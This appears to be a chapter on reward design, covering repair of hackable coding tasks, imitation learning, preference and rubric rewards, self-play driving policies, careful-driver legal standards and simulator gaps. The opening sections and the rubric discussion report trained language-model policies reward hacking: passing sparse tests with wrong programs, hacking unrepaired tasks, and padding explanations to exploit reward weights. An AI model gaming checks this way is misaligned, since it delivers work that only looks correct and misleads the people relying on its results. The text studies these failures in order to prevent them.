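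Repair during training had the best result, but its lead over repair before training is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (37.5% to 55.0% for repair during training and 32.5% to 50.8% for repair before it). Both versions applied each successful fix to similar projects. When Lu and colleagues repaired tasks individually before training, they fixed only 9 of the 256, and hacking returned to 37%.

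Repairing the training tasks after a policy had already learned to hack was much less effective. Hacks on those tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks.

Sparse tests needed a different method, since an incorrect program can pass them without touching any protected files. In one task, the visible tests used only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, which is wrong for 15. To find such cases, the system generates new inputs and runs passing programs on them. When programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong, so the system adds a test for that input. On 32 tasks with sparse tests, this reduced hacks during training from 22.3% to 2.1%.

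The system never changes the problem description, so it cannot fix an unclear one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a person should review those tasks.

### Choosing a reward when the verifier is perfect

Even with a verifier that makes no mistakes, the designer still has to make decisions about the reward. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to name a smallest set of facts that guaranteed the decision. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out every correct explanation exactly.

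The first reward combined several exact measurements. It gave much more weight to including necessary facts than to leaving out unnecessary ones, so explanations that included doubtful facts tended to score better. When a decision depended on exactly two facts, an explanation with both and one unnecessary fact earned 0.75, while an explanation with only one of the two earned about 0.43, ignoring small penalties for testing other requests.

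The model did this within 25 training steps. Its reward rose slightly, while the share of exactly correct explanations fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary facts rose from 0.5 to 2. The verifier had measured everything correctly, so the problem was in the weights.

Arunkumar and colleagues then gave exact correctness half of the weight in the reward and subtracted points for each unnecessary fact. On new requests, 56% of the model's explanations were exactly correct, compared with 53% before reinforcement learning. With 64 test cases, that difference could easily be chance. In a second run with the same reward, starting from another copy of the model, the share fell to 6%. These were short runs with one small model, so they do not show that exact rewards are generally ineffective.

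## Using human behaviour and judgement as the standard

People can often recognise good driving that they cannot define, such as yielding properly at a junction. Developers therefore try to take the standard from people by copying recorded driving, inferring a reward from it, or asking people to judge the results.

### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning turns driving back into a supervised problem, with recorded situations as the inputs and the driver's actions as the labels. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses an ordinary supervised loss. Nobody has to write a reward function, but the labels record what a driver did, which may differ from what the driver should have done.

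Another problem is that the recordings show only the situations human drivers met, but once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that small errors can therefore compound.

Suppose a cloned policy departs from the driver's action in one recorded situation out of 1,000, so its error rate ε is 0.001. It acts ten times a second, so a ten-second drive has T = 100 steps, and one might expect 0.1 wrong actions per drive. But suppose the first wrong action takes the car somewhere that no recorded driver went, such as halfway onto the verge, and the policy does everything wrong from then on. A mistake on the first step then leads to 100 bad steps, a mistake on the second to 99, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is roughly

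0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05

The exact figure is 4.9, because a drive can have only one first mistake. In general, if the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the driver's by at most εT².

The policy's mistakes do less harm if an expert driver could quickly recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most uTε, provided ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The table uses u = 2.

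| Length of drive | Wrong actions without compounding | Bad steps if the car never recovers | Limit on extra cost if it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 20 seconds | 0.2 | 18.8 | 0.4 |

The εT² bound describes the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the logarithmic loss from the pedestrian example and a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's need only grow in proportion to T. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the policy network can represent the expert exactly, and that one network handles every step. When an expert's actions vary, as people's do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

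According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert and the policy are both simple. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this, but recordings of careful drivers contain few near misses.

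### Getting labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects labels for the situations that the learner reaches:

1. The expert drives, and a program records the situations and the expert's actions.
2. The program trains a policy to imitate those actions.
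3. The policy drives, and the program records the situations it reaches.
4. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
5. The program adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy and returns to step 3.

If the policy drifts onto the verge in step 3, the expert labels that situation "steer gently back" in step 4. The next policy is trained on this example of how to recover, even though the expert would never have driven there.

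Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person demonstrated the steering. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and contained few mistakes to recover from. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed the character standing next to one.

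DAgger still treats agreement with the expert as the goal, which can go wrong when some mistakes matter far more than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. A policy that drives straight off the cliff may end up in situations where the expert's action is easy to predict, so it agrees with the expert most of the time. The paper's alternative solves this by taking into account the later consequences of each action, but someone then has to define how bad those consequences are.

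Asking a person to label thousands of situations is also slow, so recent driving systems often use a program as the expert. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) improved SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, with labels from a planner that reads other vehicles' positions directly. They found that the planner's labels were sometimes wrong. When it predicted a collision with a moving vehicle, it usually braked along its existing path without checking that braking would prevent the collision.

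Zhong and colleagues therefore had a planner simulate several alternatives, such as moving sideways within the permitted lanes. It kept only plans that avoided a collision, and used full braking if it found none. They also limited the planner's view to match the model's, because the model cannot learn to react to something its camera does not show. The share of routes the model completed successfully rose from 55% to 63% on a benchmark of unfamiliar situations. But the labels now came from the planner and a test for collisions and lane limits rather than a person, and reward functions contain the same kinds of criteria.

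### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

A policy that copies a driver's actions has no information about their purpose. It may learn to wait behind cyclists on narrow roads without learning whether the driver was worried about the cyclist or about oncoming traffic. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that the driver appears to be maximising. A developer can then train a policy on this reward, including in situations that nobody recorded.

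However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum. Ruling out that reward still leaves many others. Suppose a driver waits for one minute rather than pass a cyclist closely. If the penalty for a minute's delay is 1 point, the penalty for a close pass must be more than 1, but the recording fits a penalty of 2 as well as one of 2,000. Both lead to the same driving when the delay is one minute. If the delay were ten minutes, a car trained with the penalty of 2 would squeeze past, while a car trained with the penalty of 2,000 would wait.

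Potential-based shaping creates the same ambiguity. It changes the reward without changing the best policies, so someone who sees only the best behaviour cannot tell whether the reward included shaping.

Real drivers are not perfectly consistent either. A common assumption is that they choose the better option more often, but not always:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more reward waiting earns than overtaking, and β measures how reliably the driver picks the better option. If a driver waits 88% of the time, βΔ is about 2. That could mean Δ = 2 and β = 1, or Δ = 1 and β = 2. We cannot separate how much the driver cares about the cyclist from how carefully the driver chooses using the recordings alone. Likewise, someone who often passes too closely may either not mind the risk or misjudge the gap. A developer has to assume one explanation before calculating a reward.

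Recovering a reward does not by itself stop errors from compounding. The exponential growth in error described in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also affects inverse reinforcement learning if the learner gets no further practice in the environment.

### Asking people to compare results

Developers can also ask people directly. Raters see two results, such as two answers from a language model or two recorded drives, and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each result a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

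P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the formula for the inconsistent driver with β set to 1. The result depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose a reward model scores a drive 1.5 if the car waits behind the cyclist and 0.5 if it overtakes. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a rater will prefer waiting. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater prefers waiting, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater prefers overtaking. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

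Suppose 100 people compare the drives and 70 prefer waiting. The loss is lowest when the difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same whether all 100 people found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards waiting, or 70 felt strongly one way and 30 felt strongly the other. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single shared score. If the raters have different interests, no such score exists, and the result depends on who took part.

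Suppose 80% of passengers prefer overtaking but only 10% of cyclists do. The table shows how the mix of raters affects the fitted reward.

| Raters | Share preferring overtaking | Reward for overtaking minus reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger for every cyclist | 45% | −0.20 |
| Three passengers for every cyclist | 62.5% | +0.51 |

The action with the higher reward changed between the two rows even though nobody changed their mind. The disagreement also disappears when a policy trains on the reward. With the second group of raters, a policy that maximises the reward would overtake every time, although more than a third of the raters preferred waiting. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people would make the 62.5% estimate more precise, but it would not settle whether the raters should include more passengers than cyclists.

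### Scoring work against a written rubric

A rubric lists criteria for judging a response and gives each a number of points. This records the reasons for a judgement, which a simple comparison between two results does not. A person or, more often in training, a language model decides which criteria the response meets. The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the highest possible total. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of answers in health conversations, uses this method. Its criteria come from 262 physicians, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points.

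Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, gives handling a refund as an example of a task without a simple test, since a completed transaction does not show that the agent treated the customer well. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for this kind of training. A rubric for the task might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
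|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct amount | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when the money will arrive | +3 | No | Yes |
| Is polite | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises something that company policy forbids | −6 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

Response A wins. If the penalty for the forbidden promise were 2 points instead of 6, B would score 0.8 and win. Writing a rubric therefore means choosing weights, as designing a driving reward does, with the same risk of leaving something out. The scores also depend on the judge, and language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers.

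Brown recommends short training runs to find gaps in the scoring before an agent exploits them in a large run. In Brown's experience, language-model judges can often detect a reward hack after it has happened, even if nobody foresaw it. Developers can then use these examples to revise the criteria. Brown would still have human experts judge whether the behaviour is good, whether the goal is the intended one, and whether the agent pursued it acceptably.

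### Adding a little human driving to self-play

The methods described so far take their standard mainly from human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, instead used human data to correct a very simple reward. A car earned +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Copies of the same policy controlled all the road users during training.

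Such a reward does not determine which driving convention a policy learns. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road. If both move to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely and each earns +1. If one moves right and the other left, they collide. Self-play may settle on either convention, because copies of one policy only have to agree with each other. A policy that settled on the left would do perfectly in training but crash into people who keep right. Chess does not have this problem, because a player can win without coordinating with the opponent.

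Designers can add rules for each convention, but they have to think of them all. Gigaflow, the self-play system that the Tartu researchers took as their model, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues instead trained in two stages:

1. They trained an imitation policy, τ, on a small amount of human driving and then froze it.
2. They trained the driving policy, π, from scratch through self-play, with a penalty for departing from τ.

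The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ τ(a|s) × ln[τ(a|s) / π(a|s)]

In the pedestrian example, the driving policy gave braking, steering and continuing probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the imitation policy gave them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.58. Cornelisse and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.075, so the penalty would be about 0.044. If the driving policy changed its probabilities to 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, the penalty would fall to about 0.002. The program calculates the penalty in the situations that the driving policy reaches, so the learner gets guidance about its own mistakes, as in DAgger, though from a model of human driving rather than a person.

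Cornelisse and colleagues trained the driving policies for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's data that they had not used in training. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

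| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
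| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation, whole data set | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving, at-fault collisions fell to about a third of the rate for self-play alone. They were less than half as common as with a policy trained by imitation on the whole data set, even though that policy had an extra stage of training in simulation. The remaining collisions were less severe. About 23% of at-fault collisions under self-play alone involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% with the penalty.

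The cars also rushed less with the penalty. Discounting gives an agent a reason to arrive early, and under self-play alone the average episode lasted 3.8 seconds (38 steps). Adding the penalty raised the average to 6.4 seconds, and the cars kept longer following distances and yielded more at junctions.

The imitation policy did not have to drive well to be useful. The one trained on 30 minutes of driving reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of the recorded scenes. It seems to have helped by favouring one family of solutions, while the car learned from the reward to avoid crashes. Training also used more real-world data than those 30 minutes, since the maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes.

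With the penalty, the cars left the road about twice as often as under self-play alone. The advantage over imitation also shrank in difficult traffic. In 200 scenes with many crossing paths, the at-fault rate was 2.1% to 2.8% for policies trained with 30 minutes to 30 hours of human driving, 2.7% for imitation on the whole data set, and 4.9% for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their method keeps its lead over imitation by the same margins in these scenes, but the at-fault rates of the two are about level.

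The test's main limitation is that it used recorded drivers, who cannot brake for the car, wave it through or react to its hesitation. Some collisions were therefore almost impossible to avoid, and the test did not measure how real people would respond to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues also used simulated drivers that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, but they leave open whether the results would hold on real roads.

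### Human-likeness as a reward

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a much larger imitation model trained on the full Waymo data set. They tried two signals, a KL penalty and a reward equal to the log probability that the imitation model gave to the car's action.

Rewarding a car for the log-probability that a human driver would take the same action favours different behaviour from penalising its KL divergence from human drivers. Suppose 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. Under the log-probability reward, a car that always goes left receives ln 0.6, or −0.51. A car that copies the human mix receives an average of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. This reward therefore favours always making the most common choice. The KL penalty favours copying the mix, because it is zero for the car that does so and 0.51 for the one that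 always goes left.

The experiments fit this explanation. Self-play with only the task reward scored 0.70 on a realism measure that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Adding the log-probability reward to a reward for reaching the goal gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. Chang and colleagues could even remove the reward for reaching a destination without making the traffic less realistic, but they kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, so human-likeness replaced only part of the reward.

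### The careful driver in law

Regulators also use human driving as a benchmark, but they choose a good driver rather than a typical one. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. Its benchmark for a system's risk is that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully.

For some emergencies, guidance attached to the regulation gives numerical values for this driver's reactions. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

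Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a car doing 54 km/h starts to cut in. The gap closes at 10 metres per second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver starts braking and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. The modelled driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap is more than 21 metres when the movement becomes noticeable, and the automated system should too. If the gap is 15 metres at that point, the crash counts as one that a competent and careful driver could not have prevented.

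These numbers make the standard testable, but setting them involves choices. At this closing speed, each tenth of a second added to the assumed reaction time makes crashes excusable at gaps one metre longer. The model also covers only a few motorway emergencies.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it sets no such numbers. The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving. Courts apply that test to individual cases after the event, whereas designers of automated vehicles need to know beforehand what counts as careful and competent driving. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

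The newest UN rules cover fully automated driving more generally. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), they take effect in January 2027. They consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The second covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. The draft adopted in January required systems to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports.

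For this requirement, the new rules rely on a safety case rather than a single number, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

Less than a month before the vote, the UK raised the question of how to apply the careful-driver standard. Its proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or a behaviour-based approach. Two manufacturers could therefore define the careful driver differently and both follow the guidance. This flexibility suits situations that no simple driver model covers, but it leaves more for the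 authorities to judge.

### How far human behaviour can serve as the measure

The best argument for using human behaviour as the standard is that it contains conventions nobody has managed to write down. Other road users also rely on those conventions, so a car that follows them is easier to predict. Half an hour of recorded human driving improved Cornelisse and colleagues' policy more than a reward for safe arrival could alone, and using it took much less work than tuning nine reward terms.

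But a recording shows only one thing a good driver could have done. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park, while their simulated driver continued along the road without touching the kerb. Both are acceptable, yet the realism score penalised the simulated driver for not taking the recorded route. Recordings also contain errors. When sensor noise made a recorded car appear to hit something or leave the road, the score favoured simulated cars that did the same.

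A policy that drives more like people can be less safe. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the policy trained by imitation on the whole data set had the highest realism score, 0.755, but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policies that scored about 0.725.

A human standard can also be too low for a machine. Computers do not get tired or look away, and they may react faster than the 1.15 seconds that Regulation 157 allows the modelled driver in a cut-in. In other cases the standard may be too high, because a person can understand a gesture or a glance that the car's software misses.

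Finally, using human behaviour as the standard requires choosing which humans to use. The law refers to careful and competent drivers, but traffic recordings do not label which drivers meet that description. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their imitation policy only on the path of the Waymo vehicle, which an expert drove manually. They left out the surrounding traffic because its recordings were noisier and they had no guarantee that those people drove well.

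## What the simulator leaves out and how other road users behave

A well-designed reward can still train a bad driver if the simulator computes the wrong consequences. For example, if every simulated van brakes in time, cutting in front of one never causes a crash, and training does not discourage it. The people who build the simulator therefore help define correct driving when they decide how cars move, what the policy can observe and how other road users behave.

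### One simulated time step

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe a simulator of the same name that moves traffic forward a tenth of a second at a time. Each step has six parts:

1. The program starts from the current state: the position, speed, heading and size of every road user, the colour of every traffic light, and a fixed map.
2. The policy receives an observation, which covers up to 20 road users within 50 metres and up to 200 nearby pieces of road. It then picks an action, such as braking harder.
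3. A physics model turns the action into a new speed, heading and position.
4. The other road users move too, each following a policy, a rule or a recording.
5. The program checks the rules. It tests whether any two road users overlap, whether a car has left the road, and whether a car crossed a stop line on red.
6. The program adds up the reward and computes the next observation.

The physics can be very simple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, give the equations for their self-play system, Gigaflow. Its policy chooses how quickly the acceleration changes, and each training step lasts 0.3 seconds. For a car driving straight ahead with standard settings:

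- new acceleration = old acceleration + chosen change × 0.3, kept between −5 and 2.5 m/s²
- new speed = old speed + average of the old and new accelerations × 0.3
- distance moved = average of the old and new speeds × 0.3

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 m/s and the policy picks the hardest braking, −15 m/s³. The acceleration becomes −4.5 m/s², the speed drops to 9.3 m/s, and the car moves 2.9 metres. If the policy picked −15 m/s³ again, the acceleration would reach −9 m/s², but the program limits it to −5 m/s². The careful driver in UN Regulation 157 brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², so the simulated car cannot make an emergency stop that the regulation expects of a person.

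Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate their physical effects, such as bouncing or crumpling. It checks the path of each car's corners between steps as well as their final position, because a car at 20 m/s covers 6 metres in a 0.3-second step and could otherwise pass through a small vehicle undetected.

Once a policy drives well, errors in these checks can outnumber its real mistakes. Gigaflow's maps had gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and the program counted a car that touched one as off the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs they found. During training, they now treat any point within 15 centimetres of the road as on it.

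### Boxes or camera images

Photorealistic simulators such as CARLA draw what a car's camera would record. Object-level simulators represent each road user as a box and give the policy its position, size and speed as numbers. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) built Waymax, an object-level simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars. They left out sensors because they regard choosing how to drive as mainly a problem of behaviour, not perception.

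Leaving out the images saves a lot of computation. The table uses Wu and colleagues' comparison. Its speeds are for one server-grade graphics processor (GPU), except for CARLA's.

| Simulator | What it represents | Speed per second | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Photorealistic streets and sensors | Tens of frames | None of these, but too slow for training on billions of steps |
| GPUDrive | Boxes | 22,000 agent steps | Sensors, traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists as trained agents |
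| Waymax | Boxes | 319,000 agent steps | Sensors |
| PufferDrive | Boxes | 745,000 agent steps | Sensors, traffic lights, more than one type of agent |
| TerraZero | Boxes | 1,300,000 agent steps | Sensors, detailed tyre and suspension physics |

An agent step moves one road user forward once, so advancing a scene with 50 moving cars counts as 50 agent steps. CARLA's frames are therefore not directly comparable with the other figures. Measured speed also depends on the settings. GPUDrive's developers report about a million steps per second, but Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 in a configuration they consider realistic. They also list Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight GPUs, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero. Gigaflow reached 1.2 million after its developers began discarding steps from which the policy could learn almost nothing.

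Even so, the difference in speed between simulating boxes and photorealistic images is large enough to affect which experiments are possible. Gigaflow's full training run used a trillion steps and took less than ten days. A single simulated car taking 50 steps a second would need more than 600 years to take that many.

In exchange for this speed, the policy trains on information that a real car would not have. According to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors could supply what these simulators provide. Sisask and colleagues consider a perfect map realistic for Tartu, because they plan to drive only there. Perfect detection of other vehicles is unrealistic, because walls hide some of them and detectors make mistakes.

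Boxes can also misrepresent an object's shape. CARLA provides only a box around each light pole, and that box extends over the lane. The Tartu team left the poles out of the policy's observations, and the car occasionally hit one.

### Physics and domain randomisation

In the Tartu team's early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. PufferDrive did not limit tyre grip, so the policy did not learn to slow down. Sisask and colleagues added a friction coefficient μ, which caps the total acceleration at μ × 9.81 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car with μ = 1 can drive at up to 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. With μ = 0.7 the limit is 42 km/h, and a car that enters faster runs wide.

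They drew μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. This is domain randomisation, or varying the simulator's settings so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. The hope is that real conditions will fall within that range or close enough to it.

The team also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands, multiplying every command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. PufferDrive applies a steering command directly, while CARLA uses more complex vehicle dynamics. A policy trained with one fixed response can rely on each command producing the same turn. When the response varies, the policy has to detect and correct drift.

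The Tartu team hid these factors from the policy. Gigaflow and TerraZero vary similar settings over wider ranges but include them in the observation, so one policy can adapt to a heavy truck or a nimble car. To use such a policy in a new vehicle, someone has to supply that vehicle's settings.

The Tartu result concerns a move from one simulator to another, so it does not show that randomisation prepares a policy for a real road. Designers can vary only what the simulator includes, so a simulator that does not model suspension cannot prepare a policy for different kinds of suspension. Wu and colleagues write that randomisation alone does not fully close the gap between simulated and real tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics.

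The range of settings can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Gigaflow gives every traffic light random timings, but no red light lasts longer than ten seconds. Its discount factor is 0.999 per step, so waiting ten seconds reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, while waiting two minutes would reduce it by 33%. With long red lights, a car might earn more by running the light and taking the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights short to prevent this, and found that the trained cars also waited at longer red lights in test simulators.

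### Learning from plain boxes, then from real images

A car that has only cameras cannot use a policy that expects exact positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called Gigapixel, which draws the road from the driver's viewpoint but uses plain blocks for vehicles and people, flat strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU and draws images about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, at the same resolution.

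Learning from rewards alone would still have been too slow with images, because a network that processes them needs much more computing per step. Rowe and colleagues trained in three stages:

1. A small teacher policy learned through self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion steps.
2. A student policy drove every car in the box world using only the images. The teacher showed what it would have done in each situation the student reached, as the expert does in DAgger.
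3. The researchers paired real camera images with box drawings of the same scenes. They then retrained only the student's perception network, so that a real image produced the same internal description as its drawing. The part that plans the route stayed fixed.

They tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs realistic-looking streets and responds to what the car does. The table shows average driving scores for a version of the student that proposes a single path.

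| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 33.2 |
| The student controls only one car in stage 2 | 30.1 |
| The student copies the teacher without driving itself in stage 2 | 18.6 |
| Stage 3 does not match the internal descriptions | 18.5 |
| As in the row above, and stage 3 also retrains the planner | 15.8 |
| Imitation of human drivers from real images | 20.7 |

These results support the idea that a policy can learn much of driving without realistic images, provided its perception is carefully connected to the real world. With a stronger network that compares several possible paths, the advantage over human imitation shrank (38.5 against 35.7).

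In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, the stronger imitation policy scored 32.5, compared with 21.6 for Rowe and colleagues' own policy. They found that the imitation policy tended to drive fast and so escaped cars that were trying to hit it, while their policy gave way and got stuck. The score favoured the faster policy in these scenes even though its collisions across the whole test happened at 5.3 m/s on average, compared with 2.0 m/s for theirs.

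Plain boxes cannot show debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, so the planner never practises responding to them. The teacher can also react to a pedestrian the student cannot see. The third stage needs real images with matching scene descriptions, which are harder to obtain from raw sensor recordings.

### Traffic that follows a recording or a rule

A simulator with perfect images and physics would still need a way to determine what the other drivers do. The easiest method is log replay, in which they follow their recorded paths. Each path is realistic because a real person drove it, but that person was responding to what the original car did.

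Suppose the recorded car continued at a steady 10 m/s, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The trained car detects a pedestrian and brakes at 4 m/s². It stops after 2.5 seconds, and the car behind hits it a quarter of a second later, because that car follows a recording that contains no braking. If the reward penalises this crash, the policy learns not to brake for pedestrians. Designers can penalise only collisions that are the trained car's fault, but they need a program to determine fault.

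*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, cites evidence that most failures in this kind of simulation happen because the other vehicles do not react. The benchmark therefore also has a reactive mode, in which other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to whatever is ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

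Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the driver's preferred speed and s* the driver's preferred gap. With a = 1.5 m/s², v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 20 metres, a gap of 25 metres gives a gentle acceleration of 0.2 m/s². If someone cuts in and the gap falls to 10 metres, the formula gives −4.8 m/s², which is hard braking.

The formula controls only speed, so the simulator needs another rule for steering. In nuPlan, cars follow the middle of their lane, on a route that may differ from the recorded one. In Waymax, they keep to the recorded path. Neither kind of car moves aside for another that needs space or negotiates over who goes first. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a junction where the rule-based car always took the right of way and seemed not to treat the trained car as another driver.

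A policy can also learn to take advantage of drivers like these. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated drivers it trains with. For example, a policy might learn that pulling out is safe because the car behind always brakes.

### Why recorded human driving can fail the test

In the reactive version of the nuPlan benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 82.05 out of 100. The best planners scored above 92, and TerraZero's policy scored 94.19. These scores alone do not show that the software drives better than people.

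But in this test the human driver is the one who does not react, because the simulator moves the car along its recorded path while the rule-based cars around it behave differently from those in the recording. Suppose the driver was waiting in a queue, 8 metres behind another car. In the recording both cars pulled away at 2 m/s², but the rule-based car in front pulls away at only 1 m/s², so the replayed car hits it after four seconds. The real driver would have seen the slower start and waited.

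The components of the score fit this explanation. The replayed cars got 99.3 for progress along the route but only 85.7 for avoiding collisions that were their fault.

Jaeger and colleagues ran the matching comparison on the same set of scenes. Recorded human driving scored 93.5 when the other road users also followed the recording, and 80.3 when they followed the IDM. The human path was identical in both cases, so the change in traffic caused the 13-point drop. The two teams used different controllers to keep the car on its recorded path, which may explain the difference between 80.3 and 82.05.

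In a further test, *nuPlan-R* replaces the rule-based cars with cars controlled by a learned model. The table compares the recorded human path with PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner that simulates several possible paths and picks the one that scores best.

| Scenes | Other drivers | Recorded human path | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | IDM | 75.86 | 91.64 |
| Random selection | Learned | 94.25 | 90.62 |
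| Hard selection | IDM | 68.80 | 75.19 |
| Hard selection | Learned | 85.85 | 67.33 |

Changing the traffic reversed the ranking in both sets of scenes. That doesn't prove that the human drove better either, because learned traffic probably stays closer to what the real drivers did, which would favour the recorded path.

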